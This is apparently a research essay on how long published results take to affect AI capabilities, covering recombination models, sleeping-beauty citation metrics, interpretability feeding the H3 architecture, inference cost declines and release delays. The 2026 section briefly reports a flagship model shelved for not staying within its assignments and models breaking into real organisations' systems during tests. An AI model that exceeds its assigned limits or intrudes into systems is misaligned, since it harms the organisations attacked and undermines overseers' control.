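Results that are useful only in combination can take a long time to have an effect, because researchers must first find out which pairs work. Suppose a field has 100 ideas, which form 4,950 pairs, and can test 50 pairs a year. Testing them all would take 99 years, and if researchers chose pairs at random, a useful one would go untested for about 50 years on average. If the field then grew to 1,000 ideas and could test 500 pairs a year, the average wait would be about 500 years, because the number of pairs would have grown about a hundredfold and the testing capacity only tenfold.

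Weitzman concluded that the ability to turn potential ideas into usable ones ultimately limits growth more than the ability to generate them does. Jones (2021) explains in *Recipes and Economic Growth* that processing capacity sets the rate of growth in Weitzman's model because the supply of possible combinations far exceeds it.

Real researchers choose pairs deliberately. If experts in the invented field could dismiss 98% of pairs at a glance, the other 99 would take only two years to test. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on theories of innovation, contrasts its two main examples on this point. In Weitzman's model, innovators pair components on purpose, while a 2019 model by Roger Koppl and colleagues leaves the pairing to chance. Both models produce a long period of slow growth and then an explosion. Deliberate choice makes a large difference to how long a single result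 is delayed, but it probably helps least with unrelated work. Experts can judge a pair quickly when they know both halves, so the pairs they dismiss or never consider will tend to be the ones that cross fields.

### Findings that nobody has connected

Sometimes two findings belong together, but nobody has noticed. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, called this undiscovered public knowledge. One group of papers shows that A affects B, and another shows that B affects C. Together they give reason to suspect that A affects C, but nobody has read both groups.

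Swanson's best-known example concerned Raynaud's syndrome, in which the fingers lose circulation in the cold. Medical papers reported that patients tended to have unusually viscous blood, and nutrition papers reported that fish oil made blood less viscous. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help these patients, which neither set of papers had proposed. A small controlled trial published in 1989 found that it helped people with the primary form of the syndrome tolerate cold, but not people whose symptoms came from another disease.

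Swanson's connection was still a hypothesis until the trial, so noticing a pair gives it priority for testing but doesn't remove Weitzman's bottleneck. Specialisation makes such connections harder to notice. *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2013) reports that by 2013 the Web of Science, a large citation database, was adding more than 1.4 million articles a year in 251 fields.

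### Unusual combinations and later success

Uzzi and colleagues used that database to study how 17.9 million papers combined earlier work. For every pair of journals in a paper's reference list, they compared how often papers cited both journals with how often randomly shuffled citations would pair them. In 1980, for example, papers cited the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* together with *Life Sciences* much less often than chance would predict.

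They gave each paper two scores. The median pair showed how conventional its references were overall, and the pair at the 10th percentile showed whether they included anything unusual. The team then counted hits, which were papers in the top 5% for citations eight years after publication. These are the hit rates for papers from the 1990s:

| | Some unusual pairs | No unusual pairs |
|---|---|---|
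| More conventional overall | 9.11% | 5.82% |
| Less conventional overall | 5.33% | 2.05% |

The papers most likely to be hits combined very familiar work with a few unusual references. They made up only 6.7% of the total, and only about 9% of them were hits. Papers with three or more authors included unusual pairs of references 37.7% more often than papers with one author, which fits the idea that a team can cover more fields than one person. The study can't show that unusual references cause success, since talented groups might both read widely and write better papers.

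It also can't measure long delays, because a paper that nobody noticed until its ninth year counts as a failure. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016) studied timing directly in *Bias against novelty in science*. They scored research articles from 2001 by the journal pairs in each article's references that no earlier paper had combined, giving more weight to pairs of journals with little in common. About 89% of the articles had no new pairs. They classed articles with scores in the top 1% of their field as highly novel.

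Highly novel papers did worse than ordinary ones for the first three years, but from the fourth year they were more likely to be among the most cited. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to overtake ordinary ones. Over 14 years, highly novel papers had about 40% higher odds of reaching the top 1% of their field than papers with no new pairs, which raised their chance from about 1% to 1.4%. Their odds of landing in the least-cited tenth, rather than in the middle, were also about 17% higher.

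Highly novel papers had 62% higher odds of being among the papers most cited by other fields, but no significant advantage within their own field. We would expect this if the people best placed to use a combination often work in another field and take longer to hear of it.

The study probably understates the longest waits. To exclude trivial pairings, Wang's team counted a new pair only if another paper reused it within three years, so a pair that nobody reused for a decade doesn't count as novel.

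### Measuring a sleeping beauty

Sleeping beauties, the papers that get few citations for years and then many, wait much longer than the typical novel paper. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, proposed a way to score every paper on how well it fits this description. Draw a straight line from the paper's citations in its year of publication to its citations in its best year. The beauty coefficient B adds up how far the paper fell below the line each year:

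B = Σ (ℓ<sub>t</sub> − c<sub>t</sub>) / max(1, c<sub>t</sub>)

Here c<sub>t</sub> is the number of citations in year t, ℓ<sub>t</sub> is the height of the line, and the sum runs from publication to the best year. For a paper with yearly citations of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 8, the calculation is:

| Year | Citations | Line | Contribution to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
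| 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | | | 12 |

If the same paper had received two citations in each of years 1 to 3, B would be only 3, because early citations increase the denominator and so lower B. A paper whose citations rose steadily along the line would have a B of 0.

The coefficient, B, combines the length of a paper's sleep with the height of its citation peak. If a paper has no citations before year n and peaks that year with c citations, B is c(n − 1)/2. A paper that peaks with 220 citations in year 4 scores 330, and so does one that peaks with 22 in year 31, so the score alone doesn't determine the delay.

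Ke and colleagues applied the measure to 384,649 physics papers from the journals of the American Physical Society and 22,379,244 papers from the Web of Science, all cited at least once. Scores ranged over several orders of magnitude, with no gap between ordinary papers and extreme ones. The highest score in the physics data was more than 1,700, but only 30 after the team reshuffled the citations at random, so chance doesn't explain the extreme cases.

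About 80% of the 1,000 papers that scored highest for delayed recognition got at least three-quarters of their citations from outside their own discipline. Three of the top 15 papers in the larger dataset had appeared in *Physical Review*, but they didn't rank near the top when only citations from physics journals were counted.

Wayne Zachary's 1977 study of conflict in a small group is a clear case of recombination. Few people noticed it for about 30 years. Then Michelle Girvan and Mark Newman used its existing data on friendships to test an algorithm that finds communities in networks, and the data became a standard benchmark in network science.

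Other sleeping beauties look more like cases of a missing complement. A 1958 recipe for graphite oxide began to attract many citations in 2007, shortly after physicists learned to isolate graphene, a related material that hardly anyone could have worked with before. The recipe's later citations may come from other fields because some of those fields are new. The 80% figure therefore doesn't measure the share of long delays that recombination caused.

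### Why estimates of delayed recognition disagree

In *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, Glänzel and Garfield (2004) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that nearly all significant research gets plenty of citations within three to five years. Among 450,000 papers from 1980, they reported only 60 (1.3 per 10,000) that were neglected at first and then heavily cited.

*Better Late Than Never?*, an earlier study by Glänzel, Schlemmer and Thijs, gives the exact rules. A neglected paper had at most one citation in its first three years. To count as highly cited by 2000, it needed at least 50 citations and ten times the average for its journal. The 2004 article describes the initial period as five years, but only 16 papers met the five-year rule, which allowed two early citations.

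Estimates of how often neglected papers later gain recognition depend on which papers are counted and what threshold is used. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) found that, of 989,205 physics papers with no citations for five years, 52 averaged at least five citations a year over the next two years. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) put the chance that a little-cited paper would later be cited much more often at about one in a thousand.

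| Source | Papers considered | Rule | Number per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glänzel and colleagues | All from 1980 | At most 1 citation in 3 years, highly cited by 2000 | 1.3 |
| Glänzel and colleagues | All from 1980 | At most 2 citations in 5 years, highly cited by 2000 | 0.4 |
| *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* | Physics, uncited for 5 years | At least 5 citations a year for the next 2 years | 0.5 |
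| *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* | Few or no citations for 5 years | Awakens in the next 5 years | About 10 |
| Ke and colleagues | All fields, at least one citation | B of 317.93 or more | 0.4 |
| Ke and colleagues | All fields, at least one citation | B of 33.21 or more | 100 |

The last two rows come from the same data. *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) notes that the beauty coefficient has no parameters, but its users must still choose a cut-off. Ke's team wrote that sleeping beauties are not exceptional, meaning that no natural boundary separates them from other papers. This is compatible with Glänzel's finding that extreme cases are rare.

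Glänzel's team stopped counting citations after 20 years, so their study could not measure how common longer delays are. It would have missed papers like the top 15 in Ke's larger dataset, all of which went largely uncited for at least 46 years.

### Citations and capability effects

Neither side's numbers measure how often research has a late capability effect, because a paper can be cited long after people start to use its method, or long before. According to the beauty coefficient, citations of Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what is now called principal component analysis took off in 2002. Statisticians had been using the technique for decades by then but usually cited later versions or nobody, so the delay reflects their citation habits more than the method itself.

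Citation counts can understate or overstate a result's effect on AI capabilities. A company that uses a method without publishing adds no citations, even if its best model depends on that method. One reader with a suitable model and enough compute is enough to produce a capability effect, and that reader's paper adds only one citation. A paper can also collect hundreds of citations from researchers who tried its method on small models and gained little. To find out whether a result raised capabilities, someone has to read the later work and see what it used.

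### From induction heads to new sequence models

One of the best-known cases in AI safety began with interpretability, the study of how the computations inside a trained network produce its behaviour. Safety researchers pursue it largely because it might reveal dangerous tendencies that tests of a model's output would miss. In March 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of induction heads, small mechanisms inside Transformers that continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "Don Swanson" and "Don" comes up again, an induction head finds the earlier "Don" and copies the word after it, "Swanson". The team argued that induction heads account for most of a Transformer's ability to use information from earlier in its prompt.

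Other researchers were meanwhile looking for a replacement for attention, the operation with which a Transformer compares every word to every earlier word. Its cost grows with the square of the length of the text. A state space model avoids this by carrying a summary of fixed size from one word to the next:

x<sub>i</sub> = A x<sub>i−1</sub> + B u<sub>i</sub>

y<sub>i</sub> = C x<sub>i</sub> + D u<sub>i</sub>

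Here u<sub>i</sub> is the input, x<sub>i</sub> the summary, y<sub>i</sub> the output, and A, B, C and D are matrices that training adjusts. These models needed little compute on long sequences and did well on audio, but they predicted text worse than Transformers.

Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, joined the two lines of work nine months after the induction-heads study. To find out what state space models lacked, they took two artificial tasks that Olsson's team had linked to learning from a prompt. In the induction task, a model must recall whatever followed a special symbol earlier in the sequence. In associative recall, it sees a series of pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then the letter "a", and must answer "2". These are the accuracies of small two-layer models:

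| Task | Random guessing | S4D | Gated State Spaces | H3 | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 5.0% | 35.6% | 6.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Associative recall | 25.0% | 86.0% | 78.0% | 99.8% | 100% |

S4D and Gated State Spaces were existing designs. From their failures, the team concluded that state space models had trouble remembering what came after a particular event and comparing words across a sequence. They designed H3 to do both. Each H3 layer computes three signals from its input, called Q, K and V, and combines them as

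Q ⊙ SSM<sub>diag</sub>(SSM<sub>shift</sub>(K) ⊙ V)

where ⊙ means multiplying number by number. The shift component remembers the last few inputs. In the example, when the model reaches "2", the shift component still holds "a", and the multiplication lets "2" through to the diagonal component, which can store it for the rest of the sequence. When "a" appears again, multiplying by Q releases the stored "2".

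H3's tests, and the reason for thinking they mattered, came from interpretability. Fu and colleagues took the multiplications from linear attention, a cheaper approximation of attention, and the diagonal component from S4D. One of the tests, associative recall, was older than the interpretability work. *Zoology* (2023), a later study of recall in language models, traces it back to neural network research in 1969 and notes that several teams tested LSTMs and other networks on a very similar task between 2014 and 2017. The task had been available for eight years by the time H3 used it, and the interpretability work gave a new reason to think it was relevant to large language models.

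### How much the borrowed idea contributed

Fu and colleagues also trained models with about 125 million parameters on ordinary web text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. They tried some designs both without attention and with two attention layers out of 12:

| Design | No attention | Two attention layers |
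|---|---|---|
| S4D | 24.9 | not reported |
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

An ordinary Transformer scored 20.6. Without attention, H3 closed most of the gap between Gated State Spaces and the Transformer, which is good evidence that the tests had identified a real weakness. But the result that attracted notice was the hybrid's 1.0-point lead over the Transformer. Gated State Spaces, which nobody had designed to pass these tests, beat the Transformer by 0.8 with the same two attention layers. Attention is already good at recall, so a model that keeps a little of it hardly needs H3's solution. The borrowed idea improved the score by 3.0 points without attention but by only 0.2 with it, and a difference of 0.2 might disappear in another training run.

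The speed gains did not depend on knowing about induction heads. State space models carry a fixed-size summary of the earlier text, which made it possible to generate text 2.4 times faster than a Transformer. The team also wrote FlashConv, a faster algorithm for training these models on graphics processors, and called it critical for reaching billions of parameters. With FlashConv, they trained hybrids of up to 2.7 billion parameters that predicted text better than Transformers of the same size, though these hybrids were far smaller than the frontier models of 2022.

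*Hyena Hierarchy* (2023) followed two months later with a design that replaced all attention with long convolutions and multiplications. It borrowed a research method as well as a task. Its small test models had two layers because interpretability researchers had made that the standard size for analysing Transformers, although a single Hyena layer turned out to be enough for associative recall. On harder versions of the recall task, designs that did better also tended to predict real text better. *Hyena Hierarchy* suggests that such quick experiments might eventually predict performance at scale.

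If that is right, the lasting effect of the interpretability work may be to make combinations easier to test. A laboratory that can reject a bad design in minutes with a two-layer model can test far more of Weitzman's pairs than one that has to train a full language model each time. This gain would be spread over many later architectures and would be almost impossible to trace in their citations.

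### Should interpretability researchers publish?

The H3 case became part of a debate among safety researchers in 2023. People who favour restricting publication point out that understanding why a network works suggests ways to improve it, and that H3's designers credited interpretability. The usual safeguard, checking for capability gains at publication, would have found none in the induction-heads study because it offered no method for making a model better.

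People who favour publishing reply that interpretability is a young field that needs outside researchers to find mistakes and build on its results. Developers can't use a technique to inspect their models if they don't know about it. They also doubt that withholding results would slow anyone down much, since most capability gains have come from larger training runs and trial and error, with little help from knowledge of a network's internals.

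In April 2023, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan took an intermediate position, arguing that no general rule would work and that the decision to publish should depend on how much a finding helps safety compared with capabilities. They recommended publishing low-risk work widely and showing riskier work first to a small group of trusted people.

Researchers would have to judge the risk of combinations that nobody has made yet. This is feasible for a finding like induction heads, which concerned one of the most valuable abilities of language models and came with simple tests that any designer could run. It is much harder when the finding will eventually be combined with work from another field. Sharing work only with trusted colleagues also means that fewer people can connect it to something useful for safety, and the people who could make that connection may well work in other fields, as the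 readers of Wang's novel papers did.

The H3 evidence gives some support to both camps. It shows that a safety-motivated result can influence the design of new models within a year. However, the Stanford team could have used the older associative recall task without reading about induction heads, and a hybrid with two attention layers did nearly as well without H3's design. Withholding the 2022 study might have delayed H3, but probably not the hybrids that beat the Transformer.

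## How cost, release decisions and secrecy delay effects

The method for mixing H3 layers with attention has been public since December 2022, but a frontier model will use it only if a company decides to build one that way. A company makes several decisions between reading about a method and selling a product that contains it, and each can add months or years. Some of these decisions delay the capability itself, while others delay only when outsiders can see or use it.

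### From a published method to a product

A developer first has to decide that a method is worth testing. Its staff read about far more methods than they can try, and every test takes engineers and chips away from other work. The method improves no model until someone tests it, so the capability arrives late even though there is no technical obstacle.

A company can apply a new prompt to a finished model the same day, but a new architecture that passes its tests has to wait for the next pre-training run. Suppose a company starts a run every 12 months, and each run takes six months including post-training. An architecture that passes its tests at a random time waits six months on average for the next run to start, then another six for the model to be finished. For about a year, the company knows from small experiments that a gain is coming, but no finished model has it yet.

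The finished model may also cost too much to run. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its reasoning model o3 at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. By then o3 already had the ability, but not at a price that ordinary users would pay.

Finally, the company chooses whether to release the model. If it keeps the model secret, outsiders learn about the capability late. If it announces the model but restricts access, outsiders know about the capability, but few can use it.

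### When an expensive method becomes affordable

Suppose a method makes a task possible but costs F times what customers will pay, and the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor r each year. The method becomes affordable after

t = ln F / ln r

years. If each task is 20 times too expensive, the wait is 1.3 years when prices fall tenfold a year and 1.9 years when they fall fivefold. Because of the logarithms, a method that is 40 times too expensive waits only about four or five months longer.

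The tenfold and fivefold rates come from Gundlach and colleagues. They used web archives to recover price lists from April 2024 to November 2025, and multiplied each model's prices by the number of tokens (word fragments) it processed on a benchmark. Then they followed the models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. On tests of science and mathematics, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. The rate for software engineering looked similar, but they had only 21 data points for it.

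The rate at which prices fell also depended on the level of performance. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest band fell 1.7-fold. At those rates, a price 20 times too high would take about ten months to fall far enough for the highest band and 5.6 years for the lowest.

For someone who always wants the best model, costs rise instead. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models got bigger and reasoned at greater length. The formula therefore estimates when a fixed level of performance will become affordable, and by then better models will be available.

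The analysis also treats a fall in price as a fall in cost, though part of the fall comes from competition. To remove the effect of competition, the team looked at open-weight models, which anyone can host and which should therefore sell with little markup. After dividing by the fall in hardware prices, they attributed the remaining decline, about threefold a year, to better algorithms. A developer pays its own costs rather than its list price, so it can afford to use an expensive method internally before its customers can.

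### The dispute over the cost of a completed task

Estimates published in 2026 differ by far more than a factor of two. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), a report for Epoch AI with Luke Emberson, measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. A summary, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026), applies this rate to the past five years, but Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that the measurements start in 2023 and the earlier part is extrapolation.

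Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, measured how fast the price of a token falls at constant model capability. He used 4,605 benchmark scores to place models on a single capability scale, then related posted prices to that scale month by month. From January 2025 to July 2026 the price fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), although it did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

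| Estimate | What the price buys | Annual fall | Years until a 20-fold excess is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman | A benchmark score by the cheapest route | 13-fold | 1.2 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, fast end | A benchmark score | 10-fold | 1.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, slow end | A benchmark score | 5-fold | 1.9 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, algorithms only | A benchmark score | 3-fold | 2.7 |
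| Zhu | A token at constant capability | 1.7-fold | 5.9 |

The studies disagree partly because Zhu follows posted prices across the whole market, while the other two follow the cheapest models that perform well enough. That can't be the full explanation, because even the lowest price per token among fairly capable models in his data fell only 37% to 57% a year, depending on the capability threshold he used. The studies also cover different periods, and price per token doesn't capture the savings when a model uses fewer tokens for a task.

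The first version of Zhu's paper, from August 2026, included a result on the price per completed task, which he withdrew in November. He had multiplied each model's token price by the number of tokens it used on a fixed set of tests, but the token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which he had to apply to every earlier month. His data also covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier. Two of his three ways of calculating the trend showed rising prices and one showed falling prices, but all three were compatible with either a rise or a fall. His data therefore neither support nor contradict the 13-fold figure.

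The cost of completing a task can fall much further than token prices, as OpenAI's flagship models show. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The newer model's token prices are 20% lower, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that the newer model scored 5.2% higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test called Agents' Last Exam, at less than a third of the cost. Most of the saving must have come from using fewer tokens. These figures accompanied a product launch, so they probably show the new model at its best.

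Which price matters depends on why the method is expensive. If it makes the same model write 20 times as much text, and nobody finds a way to shorten the text, the method will become affordable only when tokens get cheaper, and the figure of 5.9 years may be more accurate. If researchers learn to get the same answer with less text, the faster rates apply. The text may only be shortened so far. In a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord about the cost of running reasoning models, Epoch AI accepts that many harder tasks inherently take more steps.

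The calculation also assumes that customers won't pay 20 times the current price, but they might if the alternative is to pay a person. Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, estimates that frontier models cost roughly 3% as much as a person on the longest tasks they can complete in half of their attempts. At 20 times the price, they would still cost only about 60% as much, although half of the attempts would fail.

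### Three reasons to wait, and one to hurry

A company might also hold back a working method that customers can afford. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow described one reason a company with a successful product might do this. Suppose a company earns 10 a year from its current model and would earn 15 from a new one that replaced it. The company would gain only 5 from the switch, while a newcomer would gain the full 15. If bringing out the new model costs 8 a year, only the newcomer would profit from doing it. Economists call this the replacement effect. It implies that a method will go unused longest when one secure company controls the market.

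The prediction reverses when the newcomer is about to take the company's customers. The company will then lose the old 10 anyway, so it has as much reason to act as the newcomer does. OpenAI seems to be in this position and not to fear competing with its own products. On 29 September 2026, 26 days after Astra's release, it launched GPT-6.1 Sol, which it described as having near-Astra intelligence at one-fifth of Astra's token prices.

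In Andrei Shleifer's 1986 model of implementation cycles, a company with a finished invention profits from it only until others copy it, so the company wants that brief period to fall in a boom, when customers have the most to spend. If enough companies wait and then launch together, the income they generate helps create the boom. Inventions therefore reach the market in clusters, even though they arrive steadily. Suppose launching now would earn 10 and launching next year would earn 13. At an interest rate of 10%, next year's profit is worth 11.8 today, so the company waits. If there is a 20% chance that a rival launches the same thing first and takes all the profit, waiting is worth only 9.5, so the company launches now.

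Frontier models come out in clusters, but this is weak evidence for Shleifer's model. Companies racing to answer each other's releases would produce the same clusters even if none of them waited for better times.

A third reason is the option value of waiting. A company that can't get its money back after a decision may do better to learn more first, even when going ahead now looks profitable. Suppose a training run costs 100, and the resulting model will earn either 200 or 40 with equal probability. Starting now yields an expected profit of 20. If the company will know in a year which outcome to expect, it can wait and pay only in the good case. Its expected profit is then 50, which is worth about 45 today at an interest rate of 10%. This reasoning implies long waits before large, irreversible steps and short ones before cheap experiments. It also implies more caution about publishing a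 model's weights, which can't be undone, than about selling access through a server.

Developers can benefit from delaying a training run because chips and algorithms keep improving. In a conversation about AI in 2040 published by Epoch AI, one speaker points out that a run goes faster the later it starts, so a developer has some reason to use its chips for other things first. Suppose a run would take 12 months today and the effective speed of training triples every year. If the developer starts six months from now, the run takes 6.9 months and ends less than a month later than if it had started today, and the developer can use the chips for other work during those first six months.

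The same speaker thinks the pressure to release products quickly is also very important. In the example with the uncertain payoff, waiting is no longer worthwhile if a rival's head start would reduce the good outcome from 200 to less than 144. Prices suggest that delay is expensive in practice. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, the Epoch AI report found that the cost of a level of performance falls about 66% a quarter when that level is new, and 32% a quarter two years later. The report suggests that new capabilities may command a scarcity premium that competition then removes. A company that delays releasing a model with a new level of performance for three months might therefore get only a third of the original price for that performance.

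### How long industry took to use academic research

Edwin Mansfield, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 76 large American companies for *Academic research and industrial innovation* (1991). The companies came from seven industries, including drugs, chemicals and information processing. They reported that about a tenth of the new products and processes they introduced between 1975 and 1985 would have been impossible or substantially delayed without academic research from the previous 15 years. The average time from the research to the first commercial introduction was about seven years.

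In *Academic research and industrial innovation*, Mansfield (1998) repeated the study with 77 companies for 1986 to 1994. The share that depended on academic research had risen somewhat, and the average lag had fallen to about six years.

These averages are probably too low for research in general. Mansfield counted only research from the 15 years before each product, and some people in the drug industry told him this was too short. The mixture of experts, an idea from 1991, would not have counted, because it took about 30 years to be used in very large language models. Mansfield chose the limit to be conservative. His work led to an estimate that academic research gives society a 28% return. Distant benefits add little to such a return, because at an interest rate of 20% a dollar received in 20 years is worth about 3 cents now. A Congressional Budget Office memorandum examined how sensitive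 the estimate was to his definitions.

The surveys also can't isolate the commercial part of the delay, because the six or seven years include any time spent waiting for hardware or a second invention, as well as engineering, factory construction and, for drugs, clinical trials. STaR reached a leading reasoning model in at most 34 months, which is fast compared with the delays Mansfield found.

In a separate survey published in 1985, Mansfield asked how well companies kept secrets. Rivals usually learned of a development decision within 12 to 18 months and the details of a finished product within about a year. They then needed more time to build their own version. If AI laboratories leak at a similar rate, secrecy gives them a lead of a year or two at most. They may well leak faster, since researchers often move between a few competing laboratories.

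### GPT-4 and Google DeepMind's unpublished papers

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and announced it on 14 March 2023. For about seven months, almost no one outside the company could see the most capable language model known from that period. OpenAI said it used the time for safety research, risk assessment and improvements to the model. If so, part of the delay was development time, because post-training continued and the released model behaved better than the August version. But the model already had most of its underlying ability in August.

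Many people used GPT-4 without knowing it, because Microsoft put the model into its Bing search engine in February 2023 and confirmed this only on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4. The three possible end dates for this one model are therefore August 2022, February 2023 and March 2023. The timing may have had a commercial motive, since ChatGPT launched in the middle of this period, but outsiders can't say how much that mattered.

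In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, from interviews with current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research. Papers on generative AI that managers considered strategic had to wait six months before publication, and researchers needed approval from more people. The reported motive was mainly to stop competitors from benefiting from the work.

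Google can use a method in its next model during an embargo of this kind, so the capability effect may come before publication, and the delay measured from the paper's date could be zero or less. Everyone else gets the method up to six months late. Secrets usually lasted longer than that in Mansfield's 1985 survey, so the embargo probably keeps ideas from others for most of its length.

### Restricted and shelved models in 2026

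Developers cited safety reasons for restricting or shelving several frontier models in 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed Astra as the company's first model with a Critical level of cybersecurity capability. This means that, with the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's rules therefore required stronger safeguards. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that a phased release began on 3 September. A limited set of organisations got the model first, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* promised it to paying users within days.

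Astra's methods spread almost as quickly. On 22 September, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* presented two cheaper models trained with similar methods. The methods took 19 days to move from the company's most expensive product to more affordable ones. High operating costs therefore caused almost no delay visible to outsiders for OpenAI's own discoveries. It is unknown how long the company had been using the methods before September.

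The cybersecurity abilities took longer to reach customers because OpenAI limited what the public version of Astra would do. When the company announced that it would retire the older GPT-5.6, one user complained that none of the newer models came close to it for cybersecurity research, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026). This is a single complaint, but it is consistent with a model that has the ability but is restricted from using it. In December OpenAI and Amazon announced that a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, would be available through Amazon's cloud service, according to IT之家's *OpenAI CEO 奥尔特曼：下一代 AI 模型或将是人类接触过的“最聪明的事物”* (2026).

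In late September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved its next flagship, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its assignments in internal tests. OpenAI had planned to release it in October. The company's list of releases on its website, which runs to early November, includes GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra but not GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra later in November, and by 17 November Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed a report on testing it with real office tasks.

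The public therefore waited about a month longer than planned for a better flagship, if GPT-6.2 Astra is in effect the repaired version. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI fixed the shelved model or trained a different one. The pattern of releases gives some support to the safety explanation, because a company slowing down for commercial reasons would have had little cause to release the smaller 6.1 models on schedule while holding back the most capable one. However, a shortage of chips could produce the same pattern, since the largest model uses the most chips. OpenAI does face such a shortage, and TechRadar quotes it as saying it retires models two generations back to free computing capacity for newer ones.

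The option value of waiting fits this case better than Arrow's or Shleifer's model. OpenAI had already paid for the training but did not know how the model would behave once customers used it, and an accident then might be irreversible. It released a successor within weeks, so competition, or confidence in the repairs, soon outweighed what it could still learn by waiting.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. The model's capability was visible even though most people could not use it. In May METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, published a result of at least 16 hours for the model. Anthropic said it restricted access for safety, though a small group of customers also suits a company with too few chips.

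Sometimes outsiders learn about a model only from its results. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, and warned that those without computer-checked proofs might contain errors. That July, Anadolu Agency reported, Anthropic disclosed that several models, including an internal one, had broken into the systems of real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. From either disclosure, outsiders can tell that the ability existed by a certain date, but not when it first appeared or which published research contributed to it.

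A model can also affect AI development before anyone outside the company knows it exists. According to InfoCity, GPT-6.2 Astra was the first public OpenAI model that the company rated High for AI self-improvement, meaning that it can speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI's researchers could have used it for that purpose before its release. When a company withholds such a model from the public but keeps using it, the methods behind it can already contribute to the company's next model.

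## How long published methods took to reach large models

A method may have to wait for scale, a missing complement, an unexpected combination or a company's decision, and sometimes for all four at once. Barnett's catalogue of 36 pre-training methods can be used to estimate how long many methods waited in total, but not why. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is only one method, but some of its developers have described what delayed it. RLHF began as safety research, and safety researchers still disagree about whether it did more to speed up capabilities or to make systems safer.

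### Delays in the Llama and DeepSeek models

Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, the two models in the catalogue, both had predecessors. Meta described LLaMA in February 2023, Llama 2 in July 2023 and Llama 3 in July 2024. DeepSeek described V2 in May 2024 and V3 in December 2024. Barnett gives a date for each method but doesn't record which version used it first, so his dates only set limits on the delay. For example, grouped-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while generating text, came out in May 2023. The delay was two months if Meta first used it in Llama 2, or 14 months if Meta waited until Llama 3.

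The delays in this table are calculated from Barnett's dates and are not figures he published. Each is the time from the method's publication to the model's.

| Method | What it does | Published | Possible first use | Delay in years (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warp specialization | Gives groups of threads on a graphics processor different jobs | February 2014 | DeepSeek-V2 or V3 | 10.2–10.9 |
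| Byte-pair encoding | Splits rare words into fragments | August 2015 | LLaMA to Llama 3 | 7.5–8.9 |
| Transformer | Processes all the words of a passage at once | June 2017 | LLaMA to Llama 3 | 5.7–7.1 |
| AdamW | Turns errors into parameter changes | November 2017 | LLaMA to Llama 3 | 5.3–6.7 |
| ZeRO | Spreads the memory needed for training over many chips | October 2019 | LLaMA to Llama 3 | 3.4–4.8 |
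| SwiGLU | Changes the activation function inside each layer | February 2020 | LLaMA to Llama 3 | 3.0–4.4 |
| Chinchilla rule | Splits compute between parameters and text | March 2022 | LLaMA to Llama 3 | 0.9–2.3 |
| FlashAttention | Computes attention faster with the same result | May 2022 | LLaMA to Llama 3 | 0.8–2.2 |
| Fill-in-the-middle | Trains the model to supply a missing passage | July 2022 | DeepSeek-V2 or V3 | 1.8–2.4 |
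| Grouped-query attention | Saves memory while the model writes | May 2023 | Llama 2 or 3 | 0.2–1.2 |
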